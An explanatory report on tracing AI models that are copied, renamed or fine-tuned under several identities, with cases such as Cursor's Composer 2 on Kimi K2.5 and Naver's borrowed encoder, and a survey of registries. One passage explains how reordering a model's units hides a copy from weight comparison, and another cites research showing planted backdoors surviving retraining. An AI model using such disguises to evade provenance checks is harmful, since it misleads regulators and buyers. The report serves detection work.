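# Detecting a single AI model registered or deployed under multiple identities

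## Why one AI model can appear under several names

A stored AI model is a set of computer files containing numbers. Anyone who has the files can copy them, rename the copy, and sell it or register it as a separate product. One model can therefore appear under several developers, brands or countries, with or without everyone's knowledge. Regulators, buyers and the original developers all have reasons to find out when this happens. Detection methods range from reading documents to comparing the numbers in the files.

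In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs code inside Cursor, its editor for programmers. The launch post, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), attributed the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not name the model that run had started from. Within hours the developer Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in data that Cursor's servers sent back with their answers, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Kimi K2.5 is a free-to-download model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released two months earlier. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's staff with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

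Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that the team chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and running speed. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor has since stated that the next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi files. Both companies have therefore confirmed the connection, but the public first learned of it from a leftover label that an engineer could have changed in a minute.

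Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Financial Express applies his figure to all training, but The Decoder applies it only to the early stage called pretraining.

### Weights, and what people do to them

The numbers in the files are the model's weights, which it learns in training. Its architecture is the fixed plan for calculating with those weights, including the order of the steps and the size of each table of weights. In the simplest kind of layer, the model multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W and passes on the result, y = Wx. Two models can share an architecture but have completely different weights.

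A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Anyone who has the checkpoint and the architecture can run the model. Most customers see neither and instead send queries to an endpoint, a network address for a model running on the operator's machines.

Developers rarely leave a checkpoint as they found it, and four kinds of reworking come up again and again:

- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing checkpoint, usually on much less data than the original training. It nudges the weights and leaves most of their pattern intact. Cursor went well beyond the usual dose. It trained Kimi K2.5 on a large body of code, then had it practice on programming tasks with rewards for good solutions, a stage that updated every weight. It also added some new layers to make the model answer faster.
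- **Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, which changes each number slightly. A version of the French model Mistral-7B at roughly four bits per weight takes up 4.4 gigabytes, where the full-precision files of a model that size take about 15.
- **Merging** combines the weights of several models. In the plainest version each new weight is an average of two old ones, W = αA + (1 − α)B, so with α = 0.6 the merge is six-tenths model A and four-tenths model B. The parents are normally fine-tuned versions of one common ancestor.
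- **Distillation** trains one model on another's outputs. It copies no weights at all. The new model may come to answer like its teacher, but its numbers are its own.

In the first three cases, the new weights are derived from the old ones. Whether two products still count as "the same model" is a matter of degree that depends on how far the derivation has gone and on who is asking.

### Copies are cheap and names are optional

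Training a large model takes a great deal of money and specialized hardware, but copying one takes only a network connection. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for tracing the ancestry of published models, put a model with seven billion weights at roughly 15 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight. A one-gigabit line can transfer that in two minutes. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, so at two bytes each it would fill about two terabytes and transfer over the same line in under five hours.

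A model's name is stored separately from its weights, in a folder title, a description page, a settings file, or the short text that an endpoint returns with its answers. Whoever controls the copy can edit all of these without changing the model's outputs. On Hugging Face, a public site that held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, uploaders can state which model theirs came from, but the site neither requires nor checks this information. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 percent of the site's models listed no parent. Most of these omissions probably reflect haste more than concealment, but an outsider can't tell which is the reason.

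AI models are harder to trace than physical goods because they can be copied and renamed. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and then passed into other products that never disclose where it came from. The committees also recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks. That was slow and expensive, but an inspector can at least find a radio on a tower. The committees are arguing for an American alternative to Chinese models, and their report should be read with that in mind, but the tracing problem exists regardless of the policy and applies equally to an American model renamed abroad.

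A model can also be renamed more than once as it is successively reworked. Moonshot developed Kimi K2.5 from its earlier model Kimi K2-Base, according to the newsletter article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. Composer 2.5 is in turn based on Kimi K2.5, so its lineage includes at least three names, from two companies in two countries.

### Ordinary reasons for a second name

Many aliases, or additional names for the same model weights, arise from routine business. A cloud company may resell a developer's model under its own product code. Volunteers and companies also keep mirrors, which are copies of a public model on another site, often quantized to fit on a laptop. Each mirror gets its own page and frequently its own title.

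Rebranding under license is common too. Moonshot lets others use Kimi K2.5 commercially as long as they give credit, and a company with a strong product but no budget for training a model from scratch has good reason to do so. A single developer can also create aliases by selling the same weights to consumers in a chat app and to businesses as a service with different terms, prices and filters. Before a launch, a developer may put a model on a public comparison site under a code name so that people judge the answers and not the brand. The code name usually disappears afterwards, but its scores remain and no longer seem to belong to any model on the market.

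An alias therefore matters when it lets someone evade a duty or a promise they have made. Finding one does not by itself prove wrongdoing.

### Reasons to hide the connection

Bans give the clearest motive for renaming a model. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public that October, the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to stop buying products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems. Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the wording quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that an outside vendor's software may fall under the order even if it doesn't carry the DeepSeek name. To comply, an agency must therefore know which of its vendors'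 products contain DeepSeek weights. The department also told agencies to monitor their network traffic, as The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports. Monitoring may detect an app that calls DeepSeek's servers, but not a renamed copy running on a vendor's own computers in the United States, because that copy doesn't need to contact China.

A safety recall would face the same problem, because a fault can persist through a name change and some retraining. *Models don't have passports* (2026), by Chang, Shah and colleagues at Cisco and the model-fingerprinting firm VAIL, reviews experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviors in a model and found that they persisted through later rounds of training. The paper cautions that not every trait survives every change. But a new name and further training don't by themselves show that a product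 is free of the original model's faults.

A new name can also obscure a model's national origin. The chip company NVIDIA publishes a family of models called Nemotron, which most people would consider American. Chang and colleagues checked the documented ancestry of 46 of them and found that 27 started from weights made by the Chinese company Alibaba, nine from Meta's weights, and ten from NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA discloses this in its release documents, so it isn't deceiving buyers, but they can't tell a model's origin from the Nemotron name alone. A less candid company could sell a foreign model as a domestic one in the same way. The incentive to do so may soon grow, because the US government is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, with the stated aim of discouraging that use, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *SpaceX's Cursor weighs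 phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

Licenses also create a motive to rename models. In June 2024, outside critics showed that Llama3-V, a project presented as original work, was substantially a copy of another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir list this among the disputes that led them to build their tool. That dispute was about credit, but money is increasingly at stake too. The House committees report that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A user could avoid that cost by renaming the model and not disclosing its origin.

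A company might also split a model among shell developers to avoid regulation. Suppose a law requires testing by any developer whose model has more than 10 million users. The company could give the same weights to three subsidiaries with four million users each. Each subsidiary would stay below the threshold, so no one would have to test a model that serves 12 million people. This possibility is inferred from incentives, and how well the tactic would work depends on whether the law counts users by developer or by model.

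The last harm can occur without bad intent. People often treat agreement between several AI systems as a safeguard. Say a hospital has three services check each scan, and each service misses 5 percent of tumors. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same tumor about once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the three services are one set of weights under three brands, they will tend to miss the same tumors, and the figure stays close to one in 20. A regulator who judges how competitive a market is by counting its models can also mistake one model for several.

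### Who wants to know, and what they can get at

How much an investigator can establish depends mostly on access to the model, and having its weight files is best. A model's owner can compare its weights with those of any published suspect model. Hosting sites and buyers who run a model on their own machines also have its files. Inspecting them now takes little time or computing power. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model instead of downloading all of it, and finishes in about two minutes on a laptop.

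Customers of a hosted service can usually only send questions to an endpoint and study the answers. The same is true of a model's owner who suspects that a competitor's closed product is running the owner's weights. Occasionally the operator reveals something by accident, as Cursor did. A leaked identifier is a good lead, but it is weak proof because the operator writes it and could write anything.

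Many of the people with the most at stake, including procurement officers and registry clerks, have only the vendor's description to go on. A registry is any official or widely used list of models, AI services or their developers. A procurement officer who relied on the Composer 2 launch post in March would have learned the model's price and benchmark scores but nothing about Moonshot. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers could demand a model bill of materials, which is an itemized list of the models and other components in a product, and back it with technical checks where the stakes justify them.

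Legal powers can give an investigator access to more evidence. The House committees began with document requests to Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and later reviewed written responses and internal evaluation records that no customer could have seen. Outsiders might argue for weeks about a question that a regulator could settle in an afternoon if it had the right to demand the model weights.

### When one name covers several models

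The reverse problem, in which one name covers several different sets of weights, is easy to confuse with this one. The Nemotron brand, for example, includes models from three separate lines of ancestry, so a buyer who knows that one Nemotron model descends from Alibaba's weights still can't be certain of another's ancestry.

One model can also appear under several names within a single product. Cursor launched Composer 2 with a faster variant at three times the price, described the variant as having "the same intelligence", and made it the default. That description fits either identical weights on faster hardware or a quantized copy that scores about as well. The operator of an endpoint can also keep its name while replacing the weights, sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, or testing two versions on different customers.

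The model behind an endpoint can change, which complicates any test that works through it. Two investigators can query the same product in the same week and get answers from different models, and a match may disappear within days. A mismatch is equally unreliable, because the operator may have switched models between the registration and the test. Anyone who tests an endpoint should therefore run the test more than once and record the date, the exact variant and every identifier returned.

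## What makes two entries the same model

"The same model" can mean an exact copy of a file, a retrained version, or an app that forwards its users' questions to a model on someone else's machine. An investigator who reports a match needs to specify which relationship they found, because a license or ban may cover one and not another. An important distinction is whether the two entries run on one set of weights or two.

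### From exact copies to borrowed answers

The closest relationship between two entries is a byte-for-byte copy, such as an unaltered mirror of a public model. Both entries offer the same weights, even if their titles differ. Two entries can also hold the same weights in files that differ byte by byte. This happens when a developer splits one large file into twenty, or converts the weights from PyTorch's format to the newer safetensors format without rounding any numbers.

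Someone can also reorder a model's internal units without changing what it computes. Two consecutive layers can be written as y = V f(Wx), where f is a fixed function applied to each number separately. Each row of W feeds one unit, and the matching column of V carries that unit's result onward. For example, if W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), V is (5, 7), and f leaves positive numbers unchanged, the input (1, 1) gives unit values of 3 and 2 and an output of 5 × 3 + 7 × 2 = 29. Swapping the rows of W and the entries of V gives unit values of 2 and 3, and the output is still 7 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 29. The outputs match for every other input too. A layer with a thousand units has 1000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and all of them compute the same function. Someone who wanted to disguise a copied model could shuffle its units with very little computation, and a position-by-position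 comparison would then find little resemblance, even though the weights are the same apart from their order.

It makes sense to treat a model and its quantized copy as one set of weights for most purposes. Quantization might turn a weight of 0.1234 into 0.125, so the numbers differ and the copy will occasionally answer differently from the original. But a fixed recipe produces the copy from the original without any training, and if the two counted as different models, anyone could escape a rule by rounding the weights.

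Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights derived from the first. BLOOMZ-560M, for example, is the public model BLOOM-560M further trained to follow instructions. Composer 2 is a more heavily reworked example. Merging models also produces a new set of weights. A merge of medical and legal fine-tunes of the same base model descends from both fine-tunes and from the base.

Two models can also share just one part. Models that accept pictures or sound usually contain encoders, smaller networks that turn an image or a recording into numbers for the language part to process. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a technical report from the Korean internet company Naver, describes a model with a ready-made audio encoder whose makers had started from OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper-large-v3. Naver kept this encoder frozen, so training left its weights unchanged. Any other product with the same frozen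 encoder shares those weights with Naver's model, and perhaps no others.

A distilled student has its own set of weights, often with a different shape from its teacher's. Cisco's announcement of its lineage-testing tool, *Model Provenance Kit*, describes a teacher with 12 layers and a student with four layers half as wide. Their weight matrices have different dimensions, and the tool failed to detect that the two models were related.

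Finally, a travel site might sell an assistant under its own brand that passes each question, with a few added instructions, to another company's endpoint. The travel company has no weights, so its assistant runs on the same weights as the other company's product. If the endpoint's operator replaces the model or shuts it down, the travel site's assistant changes or stops too. This is the loosest relationship in terms of ownership, but the model computing the answers is as close a match as a byte-for-byte copy.

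### Cisco's definition of a link

Reviewers can look at the same pair of models and disagree about whether they are related, each with a defensible reason. To settle such cases, Cisco published a *Model Provenance Constitution* in April 2026. Under its definition, two models share provenance only if "a causal chain of weight derivation connects them". Any one of five conditions is enough:

- Direct descent: a developer started training one model from the other's checkpoint.
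- Indirect descent: one model learned from the other by distillation.
- Mechanical transformation: someone made one from the other without training, for example by quantizing, merging, converting the format, or pruning (deleting weights that contribute little).
- Identity: the files match byte for byte.
- Transitivity: some sequence of these steps connects the two.

Reordering the units counts as a mechanical transformation. The travel site's assistant doesn't fit any category, because Cisco defines a relationship between sets of weights and the travel site has no weights. A registry that wants to catch resold endpoints therefore needs a separate question about them on its form.

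Cisco also names eight kinds of resemblance that don't count. The first three are an independent reproduction, two sizes in one family (such as the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights), and related models that their developers trained separately on different text (such as Google's T5 and mT5). The fourth is separate training runs that began from the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. The rest are similar architectures that different teams arrived at separately, tables of weights that happen to have the same dimensions, a shared training objective, and a shared vocabulary. StableLM and Pythia, for instance, break text into the same word pieces, but neither descends from the other.

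Cisco's example of an independent reproduction is OpenLLaMA, which other developers trained from scratch using the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Someone who compared only the two models' settings files could easily mistake one for a renamed copy of the other. But a hidden behavior that an attacker planted in Llama 2's weights would not carry over to OpenLLaMA, and OpenLLaMA contains no Meta weights to license. Excluding independent reproductions is therefore right for these two purposes. It is less helpful to someone worried about shared mistakes, since two models that learned from similar text may get the same questions wrong without sharing any weights.

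Cisco's own software doesn't always follow the definition. According to its documentation, *Model Provenance Kit* reports a "Confirmed Match" when two architecture descriptions agree closely enough, regardless of the weights. This conflicts with the rule that a shared architecture proves nothing, although Cisco reports that the tool correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA. A user should check which kind of evidence produced a match before calling it a derivation.

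### Two difficulties with the definition

Cisco counts distillation, although it fits awkwardly into a definition based on weights because the student model doesn't receive weights from the teacher. Cisco doesn't include training on synthetic data (text written by another model) among its five conditions, and describes such data as an open question for later revision.

Training on synthetic data from a teacher model amounts to formal distillation with more noise, if the developers use the teacher's text unfiltered and mix in nothing else. In formal distillation, the teacher assigns a probability p(w) to every possible next word w, and the student learns to assign similar probabilities q(w) by reducing −Σ p(w) log q(w), a sum over all the words. When developers train on the teacher's text instead, they have just one word at each position, which the teacher drew with probability p(w), and training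 reduces −log q(w) for that word. Averaged over many draws, this equals the sum used in formal distillation.

There are still practical reasons to separate formal distillation from training on synthetic data. Formal distillation usually requires the teacher's full list of probabilities, which someone with the weights can get but an ordinary customer of an endpoint often can't. Synthetic data, by contrast, is used almost everywhere. Naver's technical report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) says the team used language models to rewrite Korean documents for training, and fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to score the documents' quality. If every influence of this kind counted as descent, few recent models would be independent of one another.

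Cisco's dividing line is therefore convenient but hard to defend in principle. An investigator would do better to record "derived from its weights" and "trained on its outputs" as separate findings. Only the first bears on whether somebody copied a model, but both matter when tracing a fault, because a model can pick up another model's flaws from training on its outputs alone.

Transitivity causes a different problem. If a fine-tune of a fine-tune still counts as the same model, then a popular base model and its thousands of descendants all belong to one group. Merges make the problem worse. If someone merges a descendant of model A with a descendant of model B, the result is linked to both, and a careless reader might conclude that A and B are related even though separate companies trained them from scratch. With enough merges, this reasoning would treat most published models as the same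 model.

Keeping track of direction avoids the second mistake. The merge descends from A and from B, but neither A nor B descends from the other. The large family groups remain, though, and Cisco sets no minimum amount of inheritance. If a developer averages a model half and half with an unrelated one, and others repeat the operation with fresh partners ten times in all, the original supplies 1/1,024 of each final weight. It still counts as an ancestor. (Whether such a merge would work at all is another matter.)

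The description page for KETI-AIR's Korean model, *HyperCLOVA X KETI-HAECHI-32B*, lists Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B as its parent. Naver took that model's image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. If KETI-AIR kept the encoder, its model also has a link to Alibaba that isn't visible in its name. That link is useful to know about, but it doesn't make KETI-AIR's model and Qwen the same model. Following the chain can identify an ancestor, but how much of that ancestor remains has to be judged separately.

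### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

The encoder in Naver's model became a national controversy because Naver had entered the model in a government competition. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT was supporting five teams building domestic models, so that the country wouldn't depend on American or Chinese companies that could raise prices or withdraw a license. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, puts the budget at 1.46 trillion won, or about a billion dollars.

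The competition notice, which Digital Today quotes, called for "a domestically developed model that carries out everything from model design to pre-training" and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. It also required models to be free of licensing issues with third-party models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. These requirements left unclear whether a model with a homemade language part and a borrowed encoder qualified. As late as 7 January 2026, the ministry told the newspaper that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed.

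Eight days later, the ministry applied one. At a briefing on 15 January, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that a team using an open model must "completely reset the weights", rebuild them with its own data, and be able to prove it. The ministry decided Naver's case on the starting weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the ministry also looked for self-developed architectures and training methods, freedom from outside licensing constraints, and openness about borrowed material.

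### The Naver Cloud case

Naver Cloud, the Naver subsidiary that led one of the five teams, had entered HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. In early January, a comparison circulated among developers showing a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent between the weights of the model's image encoder and those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Cosine similarity is 100 percent for two lists of numbers in identical proportions and usually close to zero for unrelated lists. Lee reports this figure and a correlation of at least 98.98 percent, but doesn't name whoever did the analysis. Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder, so the figures matter less.

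Naver argued that the encoder was a minor part of the model. It compared the language model, which it said it had built entirely by itself, to a brain, and the encoder to an optic nerve. It told The Asia Business Daily that it had chosen a proven standard module for stability and could later replace it with its own vision technology. Critics replied that an encoder also picks out which details of an image matter, so it does some of the brain's work. Unnamed industry sources told the newspaper that the encoder made up about 12 percent of the model's weights. That looks high, because the encoder Naver later built itself has 637 million weights, which would be about 2 percent of a 32-billion-weight model.

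Critics also objected to the license, because Alibaba might change its terms. Choi Byungho of Korea University thought the model was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading of the notice, though he attributed this more to a poor choice of entry than to a lack of ability.

The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scores alone would have eliminated only one team, NC AI. The ministry also eliminated Naver for failing the independence requirement. In the translated transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu objects to "free-riding on someone else's training experience" and says that Naver never asked about the encoder beforehand. Naver argued that the encoder was a small part and that it had its own, but too late for the evaluators to consider. The other teams passed the check, including Upstage, which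 had answered a separate copying accusation with its training records. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

Ryu's statement to reporters that Naver had used outside weights "as-is", in a frozen state, is a weak point in the ministry's account. The report on the 32B model states that the image encoder stayed "unfrozen throughout training", and Lee writes that Naver described it as a fine-tuned module. The similarity figure also suggests that the encoder was changed, since an untouched copy would score 100 percent. If the two encoders' weights have about the same overall size, 99.51 percent implies a difference about a tenth as large as the weights themselves. Ryu referred to encoders for both video and audio, so he may have confused the image encoder with the audio encoder in Naver's smaller Omni model, which was frozen.

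This wouldn't have helped Naver, because Ryu required a complete reset, and further training of Alibaba's weights isn't one. Cisco's definition would also link the encoders, by identity if Naver left the weights unchanged and by direct descent if it trained them further. The better complaint is that the ministry hadn't spelled out the condition before it judged the entries. It later promised more detailed standards, including scores that vary with how much of the training a team does itself. Money Today (2026) reports that by the second evaluation, in August 2026, the ministry was checking entries against minimum standards of independence.

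Meanwhile, Naver built the missing part, the 637-million-weight encoder mentioned above, and trained it from random starting weights. The company describes the encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, published in June 2026.

### Where the two standards disagree

Cisco and the ministry would both have flagged Naver's encoder, but their standards differ. Cisco treats a pair of models as independent when the evidence is unclear, whereas the ministry expected each team to prove its independence. They also differ on architecture. Lim Jung-hwan, who heads the Korean developer Motif Technologies, argued in ZDNet Korea's *외부 칩·OS 쓴 삼성폰도 독자 제품…AI 독자성, '기여도'에 달렸다* that if someone retrained Meta's unaltered Llama 3 design from the beginning, the process would be "from scratch", but nobody would call the result an independent Korean model. OpenLLaMA is close to this case. Cisco counts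 it as unrelated to Llama 2, while a Korean team that entered something similar would meet the ministry's condition on weights but might still fail on design.

Distillation could reverse the results. A student model trained from random starting weights on a Chinese teacher's answers would be linked to that teacher under Cisco's definition. It would also meet the Korean requirement for reset weights, and would pass or fail depending on whether the evaluators accepted the teacher's answers as the team's own data.

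### Choosing the right test

For a safety recall, it makes sense to start with every copy, fine-tune and merge of the faulty model, along with every app that calls it. Distilled students should be included too, because they may have learned the fault. The authority can then test each product and clear those without the problem. If the fault lies in one component, only products with that component need checking, so a defect in the language component of Naver's model would be no reason to recall Qwen.

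A license covers fewer relationships, and its wording determines which ones. Copies, conversions, reorderings and quantized versions are the easiest for an owner to argue because they still contain the licensed weights. Whether fine-tunes and merges count depends on how the license defines a derivative, and a borrowed encoder has its own license. For distillation, it depends on whether the owner has restricted the use of the model's outputs. An owner who can prove only that two models answer alike may have no claim under a license that covers only weights.

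A government should base its origin rules on the danger it wants to prevent. If it fears hidden behavior or a license that a foreign company could withdraw, any inherited weights matter, even those of a single encoder. An app that calls a foreign endpoint is more exposed still, since the operator can cut it off at any time. The American order against products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" doesn't mention weights in that phrase, so an agency could plausibly read it to cover models distilled from DeepSeek's too. Origin rules should state what they cover, so that suppliers don't find out at the evaluation, as Naver did.

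Whether two entries count as the same model depends on the purpose of the count. A regulator adding up users for a legal threshold should treat exact copies, converted, reordered and quantized versions, and apps on a shared endpoint as one model. It also needs an explicit rule for fine-tunes, or a company could stay below the threshold by giving each subsidiary a lightly retrained version. A hospital that wants independent opinions on a scan should avoid models with any common ancestor. It should also compare the services' mistakes, because separately trained models can still make the same ones.

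## What AI registries record about a model

A regulator who wants to count models, or to find every product built on a faulty one, will usually start with a registry. The main official registries list companies, services or finished products, and identify the underlying weights by name at most. None of the laws covered here requires a filer to submit a hash (a short string computed from a file, which changes if even one bit of the file does) or a fingerprint (a measurement that stays similar when someone modifies the model). The registries differ more on whether a company must declare that its product runs on somebody else's model.

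### China's two tracks

China's system goes furthest in recording reuse. Its interim measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, pictures, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that don't offer their model to the public are exempt, so their models need not appear in the registry.

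In China, a provider whose service could sway public opinion goes through either a full national filing or a registration. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), written for a firm that sells help with the paperwork, a company generally needs a full filing if it trains its own model, fine-tunes, merges or distills one, or runs an open model on its own servers for the public. If it only calls a model that another company has already filed, it registers its application with the local or provincial cyberspace office. The company receives a filing number for a full filing and a "launch number" for a registration.

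By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives totals of 796 and 481 for the end of February, so filings grew by a little over half in eight months and registrations nearly doubled. These aren't counts of models or of companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. The 955 registered applications all run on models that someone has already filed. The 1,245 filings can also include the same model more than once, because two companies that each host the same open checkpoint would each need to file it.

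The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires every live application to show, prominently or on its product page, which filed or registered service it uses. The notice must give the model's name and its filing number or launch number. Operators must therefore disclose their aliases publicly, which no other official registry covered here requires. The choice of number weakens the rule, because it seems to let an application show its own launch number and omit the number of the model it calls.

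Names on the lists can mislead too. Sabio found a "Gree intelligent model" from the household-appliance maker Gree and a singing and songwriting "model" from Tencent Music among the applications registered in May and June 2026. Both used the track for products that call an already filed model, so a reader who relied on the names would count two models too many. Sabio also warns that a filing may use a technical name that customers never see, and that one provider may hold separate filings for several versions.

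Chinese filing numbers have started to appear in other official records. In October 2026 IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reported that the license entries for the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones sold in China now contained three of them. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) attributes them to Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models, Qwen and Wanxiang. If Qwen needed a recall, an official could search the phone licenses for its number and find the affected handsets. But a copy of the same weights filed under another name would get a different number, because the number includes the name. Apple's, for example, is "Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057", which combines a place, the name in Latin letters, and what looks like a date and serial number.

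### ERNIE's two entries

China also keeps an older registry of algorithms, which started in 2022 and still runs alongside the model filings. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, says that a public chatbot usually goes through both. A single model can therefore have a number in each.

A model can also hold two filing numbers in the algorithm registry alone. ChinaZ's *网信办公布第二批深度合成服务算法备案信息 百度、腾讯、华为、抖音等在列* reproduces an official list from September 2023. Its columns give the algorithm's name, the company's role, the company, the product, the main use and the filing number. Entry 24 is Baidu's "ERNIE large model algorithm", which powers the ERNIE Bot app and website. Entry 25 is "ERNIE large model algorithm-2". It has a dash in the product column, and its description differs mainly in mentioning business customers.

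Baidu did nothing improper by filing ERNIE twice. The rules distinguish service providers, which deal with the public, from technology supporters, which supply other businesses, and Bit Wise gives ERNIE as an example of a model filed in both roles. The two filing numbers differ only in their last two digits. Baidu's entries for speech synthesis and animated avatars share the same opening digits, so the number appears to identify the company and the order of its filings, and does not identify the model's weights.

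Other companies on the list have similar pairs. Shanghai Xiyu Technology, better known as MiniMax, has six entries, one for the public and one for business customers in each of video, images and text. The descriptions within each pair are nearly identical. The list has no column that could confirm how many models the six entries represent. There may be three, one for each pair, but there could be more if the business versions are separate fine-tunes, or fewer if one model handles more than one kind of output.

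### What Chinese officials receive

In Bit Wise's translation, the article on algorithm filing in the 2022 rules requires the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text for publication. Its "and other such information" clause could cover more, but the article doesn't mention a hash.

The newer model filings require many more documents. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists a filing form, a safety assessment, service agreements, rules for labeling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. It does not list a hash or fingerprint. The provincial office supplies the form. Sabio notes that China has no uniform national checklist for registrations, so a local office could ask for more than the guide shows.

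The same guide does require companies to give officials details of the programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content filters and one without. Filters can make two copies of a model look different, because one may refuse a question that the other answers. An official with unfiltered accounts for two products can ask both the same questions and compare the models' own answers. Bit Wise's sources expected the tests to focus on forbidden content, so officials may never have used the accounts this way.

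Applicants must declare different information about reuse depending on whether they are registering an application or submitting a full filing. According to Sabio, the registration package for an application typically includes the underlying model's name, provider and filing number, along with the service contract. For a full filing, reviewers examine how the company developed the model, so a company that fine-tuned someone else's checkpoint would presumably have to explain that. The public list does not identify the parent model.

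Registries could record a model's parent with little effort. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for AI projects on campus, has fields for applicants who fine-tune an existing model to give the base model's name, official website and origin (domestic or foreign), whether the university paid for it, and, if it has been filed, the filer, date and filing number. The form records only the immediate base model and relies on the applicant's honesty, but it would still have listed Kimi K2.5 as the base model of Composer 2.

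### New York and California

New York's registry, due to open on 1 January 2027, will list companies. Section 1428 of the General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million.

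The developer must list in its statement all names it does business under, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. These details could expose a developer that splits itself into shell companies, because the same owners would appear on several statements, provided each shell was large enough to have to file.

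The statements won't reveal a renamed model, because the statute's list of what they must contain doesn't include model names, parent models, hashes or fingerprints. A developer must renew its statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, even though none of the listed items identifies the model. A company that merely renames another developer's weights hasn't trained anything, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer under the definition as Wiley Rein quotes it.

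New York could fix part of this without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services could require developers to list each model and the models it was derived from. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that false information stays uncorrected.

California has no equivalent list. Its frontier AI law requires developers to publish a transparency report on their own websites before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, and New York copied the requirement. The report covers contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Reports describe particular models, but a developer can satisfy every item without disclosing whose weights the model was built from.

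### The European Union's database and notifications

The EU's AI Act distinguishes finished products from the models inside them. The article on scope in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the amended law, lists "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" separately. For example, software that ranks job applicants is an AI system, while the language model it runs on may be a general-purpose AI model.

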